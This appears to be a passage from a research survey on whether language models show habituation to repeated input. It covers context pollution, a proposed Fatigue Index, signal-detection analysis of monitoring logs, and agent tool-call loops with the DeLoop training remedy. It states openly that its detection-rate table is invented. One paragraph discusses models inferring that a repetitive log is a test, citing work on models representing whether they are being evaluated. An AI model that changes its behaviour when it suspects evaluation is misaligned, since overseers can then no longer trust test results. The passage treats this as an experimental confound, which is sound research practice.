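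Another remedy is to remove earlier errors from the context. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma 3 12B, and the model stayed accurate for longer when they kept fewer turns. The method suits a running sum because the next answer depends only on the previous answer and the new word. If a record from the first hour of a log explained a later fault, the method would remove that record from the context.

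*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that success declined faster with the number of steps when the context was shortened. Nine mostly older models did tasks such as updating account balances, with either the full history or a summary of the current state and a few recent turns. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with the shortened one. The shortened history may have lacked information that the models needed.

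In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which Mittal attributes to the number of steps rather than context length. However, some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. A constant accuracy of 61% per step would give a success rate of 2% over eight steps, but the paper projects 42%.

In a repetitive log, missing one fault could make a model more likely to miss the next, and the resulting decline could easily be mistaken for habituation. Correcting the model's past answers, as Sinha and colleagues did, would distinguish the two effects.

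### Leaving out the model's own replies

A more radical step is to remove all of the model's earlier replies, including the correct ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots. Four models, the most advanced being GPT-5.2, answered each message both with the full history and with a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

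Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often led to better answers than keeping the full text, partly because the models revisited earlier material less. The most recent exchange alone was often enough. Removing all the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality slightly, while removing the whole history lowered it much more. About 36% of the later messages made sense on their own, which helps explain why the models often didn't need much of the conversation.

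Omitting the models' earlier replies had a clearer benefit in mathematics problems that the user revealed piece by piece. Models tend to answer such problems too early, with invented details, and then build on those details. The omission restored part of the accuracy they had lost by not seeing the whole problem at once.

Huang and colleagues found that 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 contained material wrongly carried over from earlier replies, which they call context pollution. For example, a setting from one computer program turned up in a later program where it didn't belong. To rule out length as the cause, they took the 96 replies with the three most common kinds of pollution, replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length, and had the model answer again. The pollution disappeared in every case. This supports their explanation, but the result was almost guaranteed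 because removing the earlier replies also removed the material that could carry over.

These results suggest that an agent reading near-identical records should keep the records but shorten its own comments on them. This would reduce both self-conditioning and the copying of earlier labels, although the experiments used conversations, not logs.

### The Fatigue Index

Some researchers describe decline over long outputs as fatigue. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, propose a Fatigue Index that combines three measurements at each token the model writes:

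FI = 0.40(1 − A) + 0.25D + 0.35E

A is the share of the last layer's attention that goes to the beginning of the prompt. D is representation drift, the distance between the model's current internal vector and its vector at the end of the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. E is a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The penalty is 0 when entropy is within a range the researchers consider healthy, and it rises toward 1 when the model is much more or much less certain. If A is 0.1 and D and E are both 0.5, the index is 0.36 + 0.125 + 0.175 = 0.66.

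Most of the tests used OPT-2.7B, a small model, and outputs of at most 120 tokens. Across 27,405 texts, the index correlated strongly with how repetitive each text was (0.82 to 0.86 on three sets of questions, although the abstract gives 0.94). When the researchers used only the first 20 tokens, the correlation was about 0.4. The index is therefore better at detecting repetition than at giving early warning of it.

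The index's parts are less convincing as signs of fatigue. Attention to the prompt falls as a text grows, which is ordinary attention dilution. With a long prompt of 1,446 tokens, it was close to zero from the start, before the model had written anything that could cause fatigue. Low attention to the prompt was also worse than chance at identifying the most repetitive texts, even though it has the largest weight in the index. Entropy did much better, but low entropy is partly a consequence of repetition, since a model in a loop gives nearly all the probability to one next word.

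The index also rises sharply within the first five tokens, whereas fatigue should build up with work. Fatigue should also fade with rest and affect other tasks that use the same ability. Marwah and colleagues tested neither prediction, and they describe the term as an analogy. The index mainly detects a model starting to repeat itself, and in-context copying explains this better than fatigue does.

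## How to test a model for habituation

Animal researchers test for habituation by letting a response decline and then changing one thing at a time. Bernal-Gamboa, García-Salazar and Gámez did this with beetle pupae, which twist their abdomens when disturbed, in *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* (2021). Four groups of 13 pupae lay under a steady light for 13 minutes, and all four gradually moved less. One group then stayed under the light for another 13 minutes and showed no change. Of the other three, one received a flashing light, one a vibration, and one the steady light again after an hour in the dark. All three moved more than they had at the end of the first period.

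This experiment tested for spontaneous recovery and stimulus specificity. It did not test for dishabituation in the strict sense, because no group returned to the steady light immediately after a different stimulus. A test for language models can follow the same plan with that condition added. It needs more controls, because context length and the model's own replies can also lower performance.

### Stimulus, response and time

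Suppose a model monitors a company's computers. Its instructions are to answer "alert" when a record shows a disk more than 90% full, a failed backup or another listed fault, and "ok" otherwise. It must also judge every record separately, even if an earlier one reported the same problem. Without that last instruction, a model that stopped reporting the same full disk might be sensibly avoiding repeated alerts rather than habituating.

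The stimulus is a record such as "disk 7, 93% full", which recurs with small changes in the time and the percentage. The response is the probability that the model answers "alert" to the last record, called the test record. If the experimenter can't read this probability directly, they can estimate it from the share of "alert" answers over many runs.

A series of warnings makes a better test than a series of harmless records, even though most records in a real log are harmless. A response can't decline if the repeated record doesn't evoke it, and if the model copies its earlier "ok" answers, that could look like a decline. In a series of warnings, copying makes "alert" more likely, so it works against the decline the experiment is meant to detect.

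The time between two records can be measured in tokens, turns (messages), or hours, though the model can track hours only through timestamps. The experimenter should vary these separately, for example by adding 5,000 tokens of other text in one message, splitting the same text across 50 messages, or moving the timestamps forward by a day without adding text. If the response returns only when the timestamps change, the model has probably inferred that the warning is old enough to report again.

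### The conditions and the effects they measure

All the detection rates in this table are invented.

| Condition | Text between the instructions and the test record | Test record | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | None | Disk warning | 0.95 |
| Varied control | 200 warnings of many kinds | Disk warning | 0.90 |
| Repeats | 200 near-identical disk warnings | Disk warning | 0.70 |
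| Novel record | 200 near-identical disk warnings | Failed backup | 0.91 |
| Intruder | 200 near-identical disk warnings, then one failed backup | Disk warning | 0.85 |
| Neutral filler | 200 near-identical disk warnings, then 5,000 tokens of unrelated text | Disk warning | 0.76 |
| Second series | The same as with neutral filler, then 20 more disk warnings | Disk warning | 0.70 |

The varied control must match the repeats in tokens, in the number of messages and in the share of records that call for an alert. Two subtractions then divide the total loss of 0.25:

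length effect = fresh − varied = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05

repetition effect = varied − repeats = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20

Dishabituation is the rise after the intruder:

dishabituation = intruder − repeats = 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15

Inserting a different record has reversed three quarters of the decline caused by repetition. The experimenter should also run the series with one more disk warning in its place, to check that the recovery isn't due merely to adding a record.

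Specificity requires another baseline. Smart and colleagues define it by a rise in the response when a different stimulus replaces the next repeat. A failed backup could meet that definition just by being more alarming than a full disk. The experimenter should therefore also present the failed backup after the varied control. If the model detects it there at a rate of 0.93, repetition has cost the failed backup only 0.02, compared with 0.20 for the disk warning:

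specificity = 0.20 − (0.93 − 0.91) = 0.18

Neutral filler may allow the response to recover, but it also makes the context longer. Suppose that detection is 0.88 when the same filler follows the varied control. The gap between varied and repeated records has then narrowed from 0.20 to 0.12:

recovery = 0.20 − (0.88 − 0.76) = 0.08

The second series tests for potentiation, a faster or deeper decline when the series is repeated. Smart and colleagues' criterion is that the response in a later series is lower than at the same point in the first. Incomplete recovery or a longer context would be enough to meet this criterion. A fairer comparison is with a run that replaces the first 200 disk warnings with varied ones and keeps the filler and the 20 disk warnings that follow. If detection in that run is 0.78, the earlier series has lowered detection by a further 0.08. This difference still includes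 any incomplete recovery from the first series, so the test is cleanest after complete recovery.

The share of the loss due to length rather than repetition depends on the scale. In probabilities, length accounts for 20% of the loss. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), detection falls from 2.94 in a fresh context to 2.20 after varied records and 0.85 after repeated ones, so length accounts for 36%. Neither scale is uniquely correct, and an effect that appears on only one of them is weak evidence.

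### Sensitivity and criterion

A model that detects fewer faults may have become worse at telling faults from harmless records, or it may demand more evidence before it answers "alert". Signal detection theory calls the ability to tell them apart sensitivity (d′) and the amount of evidence required the criterion (c). To measure both, the experimenter also needs harmless test records, such as "disk 7, 84% full", at the end of the same contexts. With H as the share of faults that the model flags and F as the share of harmless records that it flags,

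d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645. The theory assumes that each record gives the observer some amount of evidence of a fault, that faulty records give more on average than normal ones, and that the evidence varies equally for both kinds. The distance between the two averages is d′. The criterion is the observer's threshold, measured from the midpoint between the averages, and a positive value means the observer is cautious about reporting faults.

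Suppose that H is 0.95 and F is 0.05 in a fresh context:

d′ = 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 and c = 0

After 200 repeats, H is 0.70 and F is 0.01:

d′ = 0.524 + 2.326 = 2.85 and c = −½(0.524 − 2.326) = 0.90

The two formulas together imply that z(H) = d′/2 − c. Lower sensitivity accounts for 0.22 of the 1.12 fall in z(H) and the higher criterion for 0.90, so most of the fall comes from greater caution. If the detection rate had fallen to the same level but F had risen to 0.30, c would have stayed at 0 and d′ would have fallen to 1.05, so the whole change would have been a loss of sensitivity.

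Real models differ in this way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that were almost equally accurate at deciding whether to use a software tool (0.65 and 0.64, averaged over cases that did and did not need it), but one rarely used the tool and the other used it most of the time. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), none of four commercial models labelled more than 16% of AI-written chat messages as AI-written. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 could partly tell the messages apart, since its confidence ratings put an AI-written message above a human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt.

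Greater caution isn't necessarily a fault. If missed faults and false alarms are equally costly and a share p of the records are faults, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

With d′ = 3.29 and p = 5%, this gives 2.94/3.29, or 0.90. An ideal observer who had learned that one record in 20 was a fault would therefore become just as cautious as the model in the example, which is another reason to match the share of faults across conditions. But when Laubrock told language models how common each kind of text was, those without post-training (the training that turns them into assistants) adjusted too little and most of the post-trained ones adjusted too much.

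The calculation breaks down when false alarms are very rare. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that many experiments on human vigilance have this problem. Growing caution should lower both detection and false alarms, but if there are no false alarms to begin with, only detection can fall, and the change looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. The value of z(0) is also infinite. A common correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses for people's guesses about whether a teammate is an AI, adds half a response:

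F* = (false alarms + 0.5) / (harmless records + 1)

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) applies the correction to both hits and false alarms so that it can't bias c. But if the model makes no false alarms, the correction can't recover the true false-alarm rate, and d′ depends on how many harmless records were tested. With 70 hits in 100 faults and no false alarms, d′ is 3.10 for 100 harmless records and 3.81 for 1,000. The better solution is to use harder harmless records, such as one showing a disk that is 89% full, so that the model makes some false alarms from the start.

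The assumption of equal variation also matters. Cacioli (2026) tested it in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* on three models answering factual questions, using the probability a model gave its own answer as the evidence. If the evidence varies equally, a plot of z(H) against z(F) should have a slope of 1, but the slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set, and as low as 0.52. With a slope of 0.6, more caution could cut false alarms from 5% to 1% while lowering detection only from 95% to 89%. Most of the fall to 70% in the example would then come from a loss of sensitivity, which reverses the conclusion.

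An experimenter can avoid the assumption by recording the probability of "alert" for every test record and calculating H and F at several thresholds. Temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, must stay the same throughout. Cacioli found that changing it affected the measured sensitivity as well as the criterion, though he had expected only the criterion to move.

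A model may also prefer one of the two answer words, whatever the question. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question, so that "no" rather than "yes" meant the model should act. If τ is the true threshold and b is the preference for "no", the original wording measures τ + b and the reversed wording measures τ − b, so half the difference between the two measurements is b. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the preference explained nearly all the apparent caution. To control for it, half of the test questions about the log could ask whether it is safe to ignore the record.

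### What each explanation predicts

The next table shows how each process, acting alone, would affect detection of the test record. It assumes that the model answers every record and that its answers stay in the context, except in the last row, where the experimenter has replaced them with the correct answers.

| Condition | Habituation | Copying | Attention dilution | Interference | Length | Self-conditioning |
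|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied control | No change | Same or higher | Lower | No change | Lower | Lower after errors |
| Repeats | Lower than varied control | Same or higher | Like varied control, or lower | No change, but more false alarms | Like varied control | Lower after errors |
| Novel record | Like varied control | Same or higher | Like varied control | No change | Like varied control | Lower after errors |
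| Intruder | Partly restored | Same or higher | Not restored | No change | Not restored | Not restored |
| Neutral filler | Partly restored | Same or higher | Lower still | No change | Lower still | Not restored |
| Second series | Faster decline | Same or higher | Lower still | More false alarms | Lower still | Lower after errors |
| Repeats, correct answers supplied | Still lower | Same or higher | Same as with own answers | Same as with own answers | Same as with own answers | No decline |

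The intruder condition is the most informative, because only habituation predicts that one different record will restore the response. The experimenter should present that record without any text that suggests a new task, unlike the simulated exchange that Wang and Sun inserted. The intruder could also cause sensitization, making the model more likely to flag any record. In that case, false alarms on harmless records would rise along with detection.

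Dilution and length make similar predictions because both depend on how much other text is present. Their predictions may differ in the repeats condition, since near-identical records match the same queries as the test record and can take more attention from it than varied records do. To tell the two explanations apart with confidence, an experimenter would have to change the attention weights.

False alarms reveal interference. Every outdated record says that the disk is more than 90% full, so a model that retrieves one by mistake still answers correctly when the test record is a disk warning, but raises a false alarm when the test record says 84%. Another check is to ask about the first record instead of the last. Chattaraj and Raj found in all 39 of their models that earlier items interfered with later ones more than the reverse, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in people. If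 interference is the cause, the model should therefore answer better about the first record than about the last.

The shape of the accuracy curve also helps distinguish habituation from interference. Under habituation, accuracy should approach a floor, while Wang and Sun found that under interference it kept falling by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of updates. In their comparison, people's recall levelled off. An experiment may need many records to tell the two patterns apart. For example, a hypothetical curve that falls exponentially from 0.90 toward a floor of 0.70 and another that loses 0.05 with each doubling could both be at 0.70 after 80 records. After 320, the first would still be at 0.70 and the second would be at 0.60.

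If an experimenter uses a log of harmless records, the main alternative to habituation as an explanation for declining performance is that the model is copying its earlier answers. One control is to replace those answers with a description, such as "the model has marked 200 records as ok". In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a similar change removed nearly all of small models' tendency to repeat a failed tool call. If performance still declines after this change, the cause is probably something other than copying.

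### Recovery and persistent state

A standard transformer always recovers in a new context. If that context contains only the instructions and the test record, the model receives the same input as in the fresh-context condition, so its detection rate returns to 0.95 whatever caused the decline. This recovery is therefore not evidence of habituation.

Filler between the last repeat and the test record could restore the response within one context, because an attention head can learn to give distant records very little weight. This is possible even though, as *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out, standard attention has no mechanism for selectively inhibiting outdated entries.

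The filler must not resemble the records. In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023), a model received ten facts, then several repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty", and then a question about one of the facts. Recall fell slowly as repetitions increased, but it fell much more when the text in between contained other facts, especially about the same people.

New filler can also act as an intruder. Moving an animal to new surroundings creates a similar problem. Dissegna and colleagues describe an experiment by Hall and Channell in which rats stopped turning toward a flashing light, then started again when they were moved to a second place. The effect disappeared when the rats already knew the second place, so general arousal probably caused it. For a model, the experimenter can include samples of the filler before the first disk warning, so that the filler is familiar when it later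 separates the repeats from the test.

Recovery is less trivial in a model with recurrent layers. In the simplest case, the layer keeps a fraction a of its existing state at each new token, so after m tokens of filler, a fraction a^m of the earlier records' trace remains. With a = 0.99, that is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.7% after 500. If this state caused the decline, the response should recover at a rate that matches the trace's decay, and a jump in the timestamps should make no difference. A new conversation normally resets the state, so recovery is still guaranteed there unless the system saves and reloads it.

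Many agents also keep notes in a file. After a week of warnings, an agent might write "disk 7 alerts are routine" and read this at the start of each session. Its response to the alerts may then stay low in a new context. To find out why, the experimenter can run the new session with the file, without it, and with an unrelated file of the same length. If deleting the sentence about disk 7 restores the response completely, the agent was following the note.

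The notes resemble the surroundings in context-specific habituation, in which an animal ignores a stimulus only in the place where it learned to. Dissegna and colleagues describe a test based on extinction, in which the animal spends time in that place without the stimulus and responds again when the stimulus returns. An agent could likewise work through several sessions with its notes but no disk warnings, updating the notes as it goes, before the warnings resume.

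If the system updates its weights during use, the fresh-context condition matters most. The experimenter gives identical prompts to the updated model and a copy from before the series, so any difference must come from the weights. The experimenter can then have the updated model process other material for a while before testing it again, which is the closest equivalent to withholding the stimulus from an animal.

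### Position, earlier replies and suspicion

The test record should be the same distance from the instructions in every condition except the fresh context. Otherwise, a model may do worse only because the instructions are further away. The experimenter can also repeat the instructions just before the test record, but this needs its own control, since repeating the rules in Serval's ledger task was associated with far more errors. The first disk warning should not be at the very start of the text, because a model's activations can be abnormal there.

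The question about the test record must also keep the same wording and position throughout, because its position can reverse the effect of repetition, as in *When More Becomes Less*.

The experimenter should run each series with three versions of the history: one with the model's own answers, one with correct answers supplied in their place (as Sinha and colleagues did), and one with no answers. A decline that appears in all three versions can't come from the model's own replies.

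A model may also answer "ok" because 200 almost identical warnings look artificial. It could take them as signs that the sensor is broken, that someone already knows about the disk, or that the whole log is a test. Laubrock cites work by Heidari and colleagues in which a model represented whether it was being evaluated even before post-training, and fine-tuning strengthened this representation. The varied control doesn't solve this problem, because varied warnings look more natural.

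With a reasoning model, the experimenter can check the written reasoning for inferences about the situation, such as that the log is a test, although the model may not write them down. The experimenter can also add the same explanation to every condition, for example that a faulty cooling system is causing real warnings on many machines and that an auditor needs a separate decision for each. If the decline disappears, it probably came from an inference about the situation. The experimenter should ask the model directly whether the log is a test only in separate runs, since the question could give it that idea.

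The analysis should compare each record with itself, because an experimenter can put the same record through every condition, which is rarely possible with animals. Suppose that 200 test records are each run once after varied records and once after repeats, and that 42 of them trigger an alert only after varied records and 2 only after repeats. The difference in alert rate is 40/200, or 0.20, with a standard error of 0.030. Two separate sets of 200 records with the same alert rates would give a standard error of 0.039, and each set would need about two thirds more records to bring it down to 0.030.

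Answers from the same run are not independent, because an early error can affect many later ones. Serval therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling whole ledgers. It also ran three ledgers four times each, with identical settings, to measure how much the results vary by chance. The number of errors differed by at most one.

To test for specificity, the experimenter should choose the largest loss that counts as negligible for the novel record, such as 0.03, before running the experiment, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Finding no significant loss is not enough, because an experiment with too little data can miss a real one. Serval had planned to count one remedy as successful if errors did not rise significantly, but later criticized this rule because having too little data makes it easier to satisfy.

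### Which criteria existing studies have tested

Existing studies cover only parts of this design, and none of those in the table below shows both decline and spontaneous recovery, the two necessary conditions. *When More Becomes Less* comes closest. It has 16,230 curves, each for one combination of model, sentence opening and word, and 55% of them peaked by ten copies and had lost more than 30% of their peak by 30 copies. Adding an intruder and some filler to this experiment would take little extra work.

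The study of activations in Qwen3-4B also found declines in several layers, but the first word's position near the start of the text could explain them. Two studies of agents are less directly relevant. In *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an agent was much less likely to repeat a tool call when its context still held the record of that call. The response weakened after one exposure, but the obvious reason is that the agent had already done the job. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) measured how many words models wrote about tool failures that occurred at different rates. Mao notes that the design can't separate sensitivity from criterion, because it doesn't record whether a model detected each failure.

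| Study and response | Decline with repetition | Varied control of equal length | Spontaneous recovery | Stimulus specificity | Dishabituation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When More Becomes Less*: probability of a repeated noun in a new sentence | Met in most models | Inconclusive | Not tried | Inconclusive | Not tried |
| Xu and colleagues: probability of a repeated sentence | Failed, because it rises | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
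| Serval: recognition of duplicate records | Failed at short distances, unclear at long ones | Not tried | Not tried | Doubtful, because the model mistook new codes for old ones | Not tried |
| Wang and Sun: recall of the latest value | Met, but without levelling off | Partly met | Not tried | Not tried | Unclear, because the inserted exchange also marked a new task |
| Sinha and colleagues: accuracy of a running sum | Met, partly because of earlier errors | Not tried | Not tried, except by deleting earlier turns | Not tried | Not tried |
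| Chen and colleagues: repetition of a tool call | Met after one record, but task completion explains it | Not tried | Only by deleting the record | Not tried | Not tried |
| Mao: length of explanations for tool failures | Inconclusive | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |

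## Agents that repeat their own actions

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools. It writes much of the repetitive text in its context itself, whereas in most of the experiments so far an experimenter wrote that text. A program sends the model its instructions, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a search or a command. The program runs the tool, appends the call and its result (the observation) to the context, and sends everything back to the model. This cycle continues until the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit its developers set, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains.

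The model processes its whole history again at every step. In a navigation task from *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), the median input for Gemini 3 Flash grew from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the 40th. If the growth is steady, the total input over 40 steps is 40 × (1,100 + 32,600)/2, or 674,000 tokens, which is close to the 649,000 that a median run used. At that rate of growth, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

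The history also tends to be repetitive. An agent usually has only a few tools, its calls all have the same format, and many results differ in just a few fields. Chen and colleagues found that 47% of Qwen3-8B's tool calls in the runs they analysed were near-duplicates of earlier ones, such as the same search with one argument changed.

### Loops

Many repeated calls are useful. An agent that has edited a file may need to read it again. Chen and colleagues therefore count a repeat as a loop only if it returns the same observation as before and so adds nothing. If aₜ is the tool call at step t and oₜ is its observation, step t is a loop when

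aₜ = aᵢ and oₜ = oᵢ for some earlier step i

Calls that differ only in spacing or in the order of their arguments count as the same call. The loop rate is the share of runs that contain at least one loop. This definition of a loop suits tasks in which only the agent's own actions change anything. But an agent that checks a server every minute repeats its call on purpose, and a long series of "healthy" results would be counted as loops.

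The main test, CodeGym, turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and got row 3, column 0. It then ran the same search twice more and got the same answer, because it did not mark that server as visited until later in the run.

Qwen3-8B attempted 300 tasks of at most 30 turns each. With its full history in the context, it looped in 29.0% of runs. Chen and colleagues then tested context compression, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary. Whenever the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, the program kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and the model summarized the rest. With compression, the model looped in 57.3% of runs, and in 64.7% when the threshold was 2,048 tokens. Compression mainly increased exact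 repetition. These loops rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions, while near-duplicates became less common.

Larger models also looped more under compression. Qwen3-32B looped in 26.0% of runs without compression and 38.5% with it. On the tasks long enough to trigger compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, looping in about 44% of runs either way. The thresholds that triggered compression (1,400 tokens for the Gemini models) are far lower than those of most working agents, so these rates measure the effect of compression in a small context, not how often agents loop in practice.

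### Loops and failed tasks

Under compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of the runs without one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85% and 68%. This correlation doesn't establish that looping causes failure. Hard tasks take more steps, which gives an agent more chances to loop, and an agent that has lost track of a task may both loop and fail.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues added a program that refused every repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. The program then carried out a loop in only 5.7% of runs, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.3%. Running the redundant calls was evidently not the main reason that Qwen3-8B failed. But the agent still used turns to propose those calls, so the experiment does not show how well it could have done by using the turns for something else.

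### Forgetting, copying or overlooking the record

An agent might repeat a call for at least three reasons. The record of the call may no longer be in its context (forgetting), the record may make another such call more likely (in-context copying), or the record may have too little influence on the next action (overlooking). Removing the record distinguishes these explanations. If the agent has been copying, it should then repeat the call less often. If it has been overlooking the record, little should change. If the record has been making repetition less likely, the agent should repeat the call more often.

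Chen and colleagues prepared 300 histories from compressed runs and, for each, sampled Qwen3-8B's next action eight times with the record of the latest completed call in the context and eight times without it. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it, whereas copying from the context would lead to more repeats with the record. The wording of the record hardly mattered. At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line description instead, and 43.3% with neither.

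Another experiment rewound runs to just before the agent first made the call that it later repeated. The model chose that call 74% of the time. Adding a note that someone had proposed the call without running it did not change the rate, although we would expect an increase if the model were copying. When the note also gave the result, the rate fell to 29%. Right after the agent had actually made the call, the rate was 4.9%. The model was already likely to choose the call at these points, and it avoided repeating the call mainly because it knew the result.

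Forgetting thus explains most of the repetition that compression adds. In 32.1% of the compressed runs, the agent repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. In another 25.2%, it repeated a call that was still in the context verbatim. That is close to the 29.0% rate with full history, where forgetting can't be the cause.

The most likely explanation for these remaining loops is that the agent overlooks the record. It does so rarely, but a small chance of a repeat at each step can affect many runs. If the chance were 3.3% at each of 11 steps, 31% of runs would contain at least one repeat (1 − 0.967¹¹). This is an illustration, not a prediction, because the 3.3% comes from compressed histories and covers only the latest call.

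Copying may still matter once a loop has begun. Under compression, looping runs of Qwen3-8B averaged 6.5 loops, and none of these experiments varied the number of copies of a call in the context. Xu and colleagues' self-reinforcement effect suggests that five copies of a call could encourage another, even if a single copy discourages repetition. The loop rate rose to 65.7% under a setting that lowers the probability of tokens already in the text, which would probably discourage copying. This is weak evidence against copying, because the setting also penalizes the tool names that the agent needs for any valid call.

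Loops also became more frequent as runs went on. With full history, they made up 2.3% of the first five steps and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. Later steps have more earlier calls to repeat, and the runs that last that long are mostly on difficult tasks, so the increase doesn't show that repetition gradually weakens the agent's use of its records.

### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues' remedy, DeLoop, uses the agent's own runs as training data. Each training example contains the history before a loop and two possible next actions. The looping action is rejected in favor of the first later action in the same run that is neither a loop nor the same call as the rejected one, such as marking the server as visited. No one has to judge whether the agent solved the task, and 83% of the examples came from runs that failed.

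The training method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model's weights to reduce

L = −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻))

Here r⁺ is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred action's probability to its probability before training, and r⁻ is the same quantity for the loop. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference between r⁺ and r⁻ affects the loss. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more probable relative to the loop.

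Training on 8,000 examples reduced the loop rate of Qwen3-8B under compression from 57.3% to 6.1%. The model had to learn from the contrast between the two actions, since a model trained only to imitate the preferred actions still looped in 37.7% of runs. The success rate hardly changed in Qwen3-8B (25.1% to 25.9%), but rose from 45.1% to 52.3% in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 37.7% to 44.8% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

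Much of the improvement came from stopping sooner. Training shortened the average run of Qwen3-8B from 15.0 steps to 4.7. At 250 points where the original agent had looped, training lowered the share of repeats from 15.6% to 6.0% and raised the share of final answers from 3.6% to 24.0%, but the model chose the recorded way out of the loop no more often than before. Shorter runs offer fewer chances to loop, but loops also fell from 22.3% to 4.1% of steps 6 to 10, so run length doesn't explain the whole improvement. On the tasks that the trained agent finished within four steps on average, it was right as often as the untrained agent, which took 13 steps.

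Training also reduced useful repeats, meaning repeated calls that returned new information, from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps. This would be a drawback in an agent that has to keep checking something. Results varied in other environments. A version trained with additional examples halved the loop rate in ALFWorld, a simulated household, but still looped in 83.5% of runs in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments.

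### In-context locking

An agent can also repeat itself without making the same call twice, by holding on to its first idea. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models in three simulated environments with hidden rules. In one, the agent moves around a grid of 100 squares and has to work out how five letters affect its score and energy. All five models scored well below human participants. After reading through the runs, Luo and colleagues traced the failures to gaps in basic abilities and to what they call in-context locking. A locked agent sticks to its early assumptions and habits and tries only small variations on them.

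Their statistical evidence is the entropy of GLM-4.5's next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A model that gives two possible next tokens a probability of 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit. If it gives them 95% and 5%, the entropy is 0.29 bits. In all three environments, the median entropy fell as the runs went on and rose again near the end. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to the greater uncertainty of writing the final answer.

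The fall in entropy shows that the model's next tokens became more predictable, but not that its ideas had become fixed. Entropy should also fall in an agent that has worked out the rules and is right to be confident. In-context copying predicts a fall in any long text with a recurring format, whatever the agent believes. A more direct test would change one of the hidden rules halfway through and measure how long the agent took to notice. Another test would compare entropy between runs that settled on a wrong rule and runs that settled on the right one.

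Luo and colleagues also found that more steps did not reliably help. In the grid environment, GLM-4.5's score peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. In a simulated genetics laboratory, it did best with 25 steps, the fewest they tried. The agent made better use of additional steps when the program cleared the context shortly before it was full and prompted the agent to consult its notes. Clearing the context removes the agent's earlier pattern of behaviour and also shortens the context, so either change could explain the improvement.

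### Gemini 2.5 playing Pokémon

In March 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The agent finished the game in 813 hours, then in 406.5 hours on a second run with a fixed version of the software around the model. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) notes that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans.

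This is expected if copying grows stronger as past actions accumulate. But the report calls the observation anecdotal, and it doesn't count the repeats or compare them with those in a shorter context. The long contexts also held summaries of earlier play and a map that filled in as the agent explored, and the agent may have been in harder parts of the game by then, so the repetition may have had other causes. A simple test would be to save the game at such a point, continue once with the long context and once with a short summary, and count how often each agent repeated old actions. The model could still work with long inputs. A separate copy of it planned routes through mazes from contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, usually in a single attempt at a well-defined problem.

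### Frequency bias

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on whether agents copy frequent actions. The agent chooses among ten buttons, each with a different average reward, after seeing a list presented as its earlier choices and what they earned. The experimenters wrote these lists, starting with random choices and then repeating the last one up to 100 times.

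Gemma 2 with two billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, and became more certain as the repeats increased. Schmied and colleagues call this frequency bias. The version with 27 billion parameters chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time and became less certain of its choice with more repeats. This drop in certainty is consistent with habituation, but Schmied and colleagues did not test for recovery or specificity. The larger model mostly chose the best button it had already tried and neglected the others.

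Here the record of an action encourages repetition, while in Chen and colleagues' experiment it prevented repetition. The tasks may explain the difference, because repeating a search that has already returned its answer is useless, but pressing a button again always earns another reward. The tendency to copy may appear mainly when the history gives no clear reason not to repeat an action. Model size probably matters too, since the bias had nearly disappeared at 27 billion parameters.

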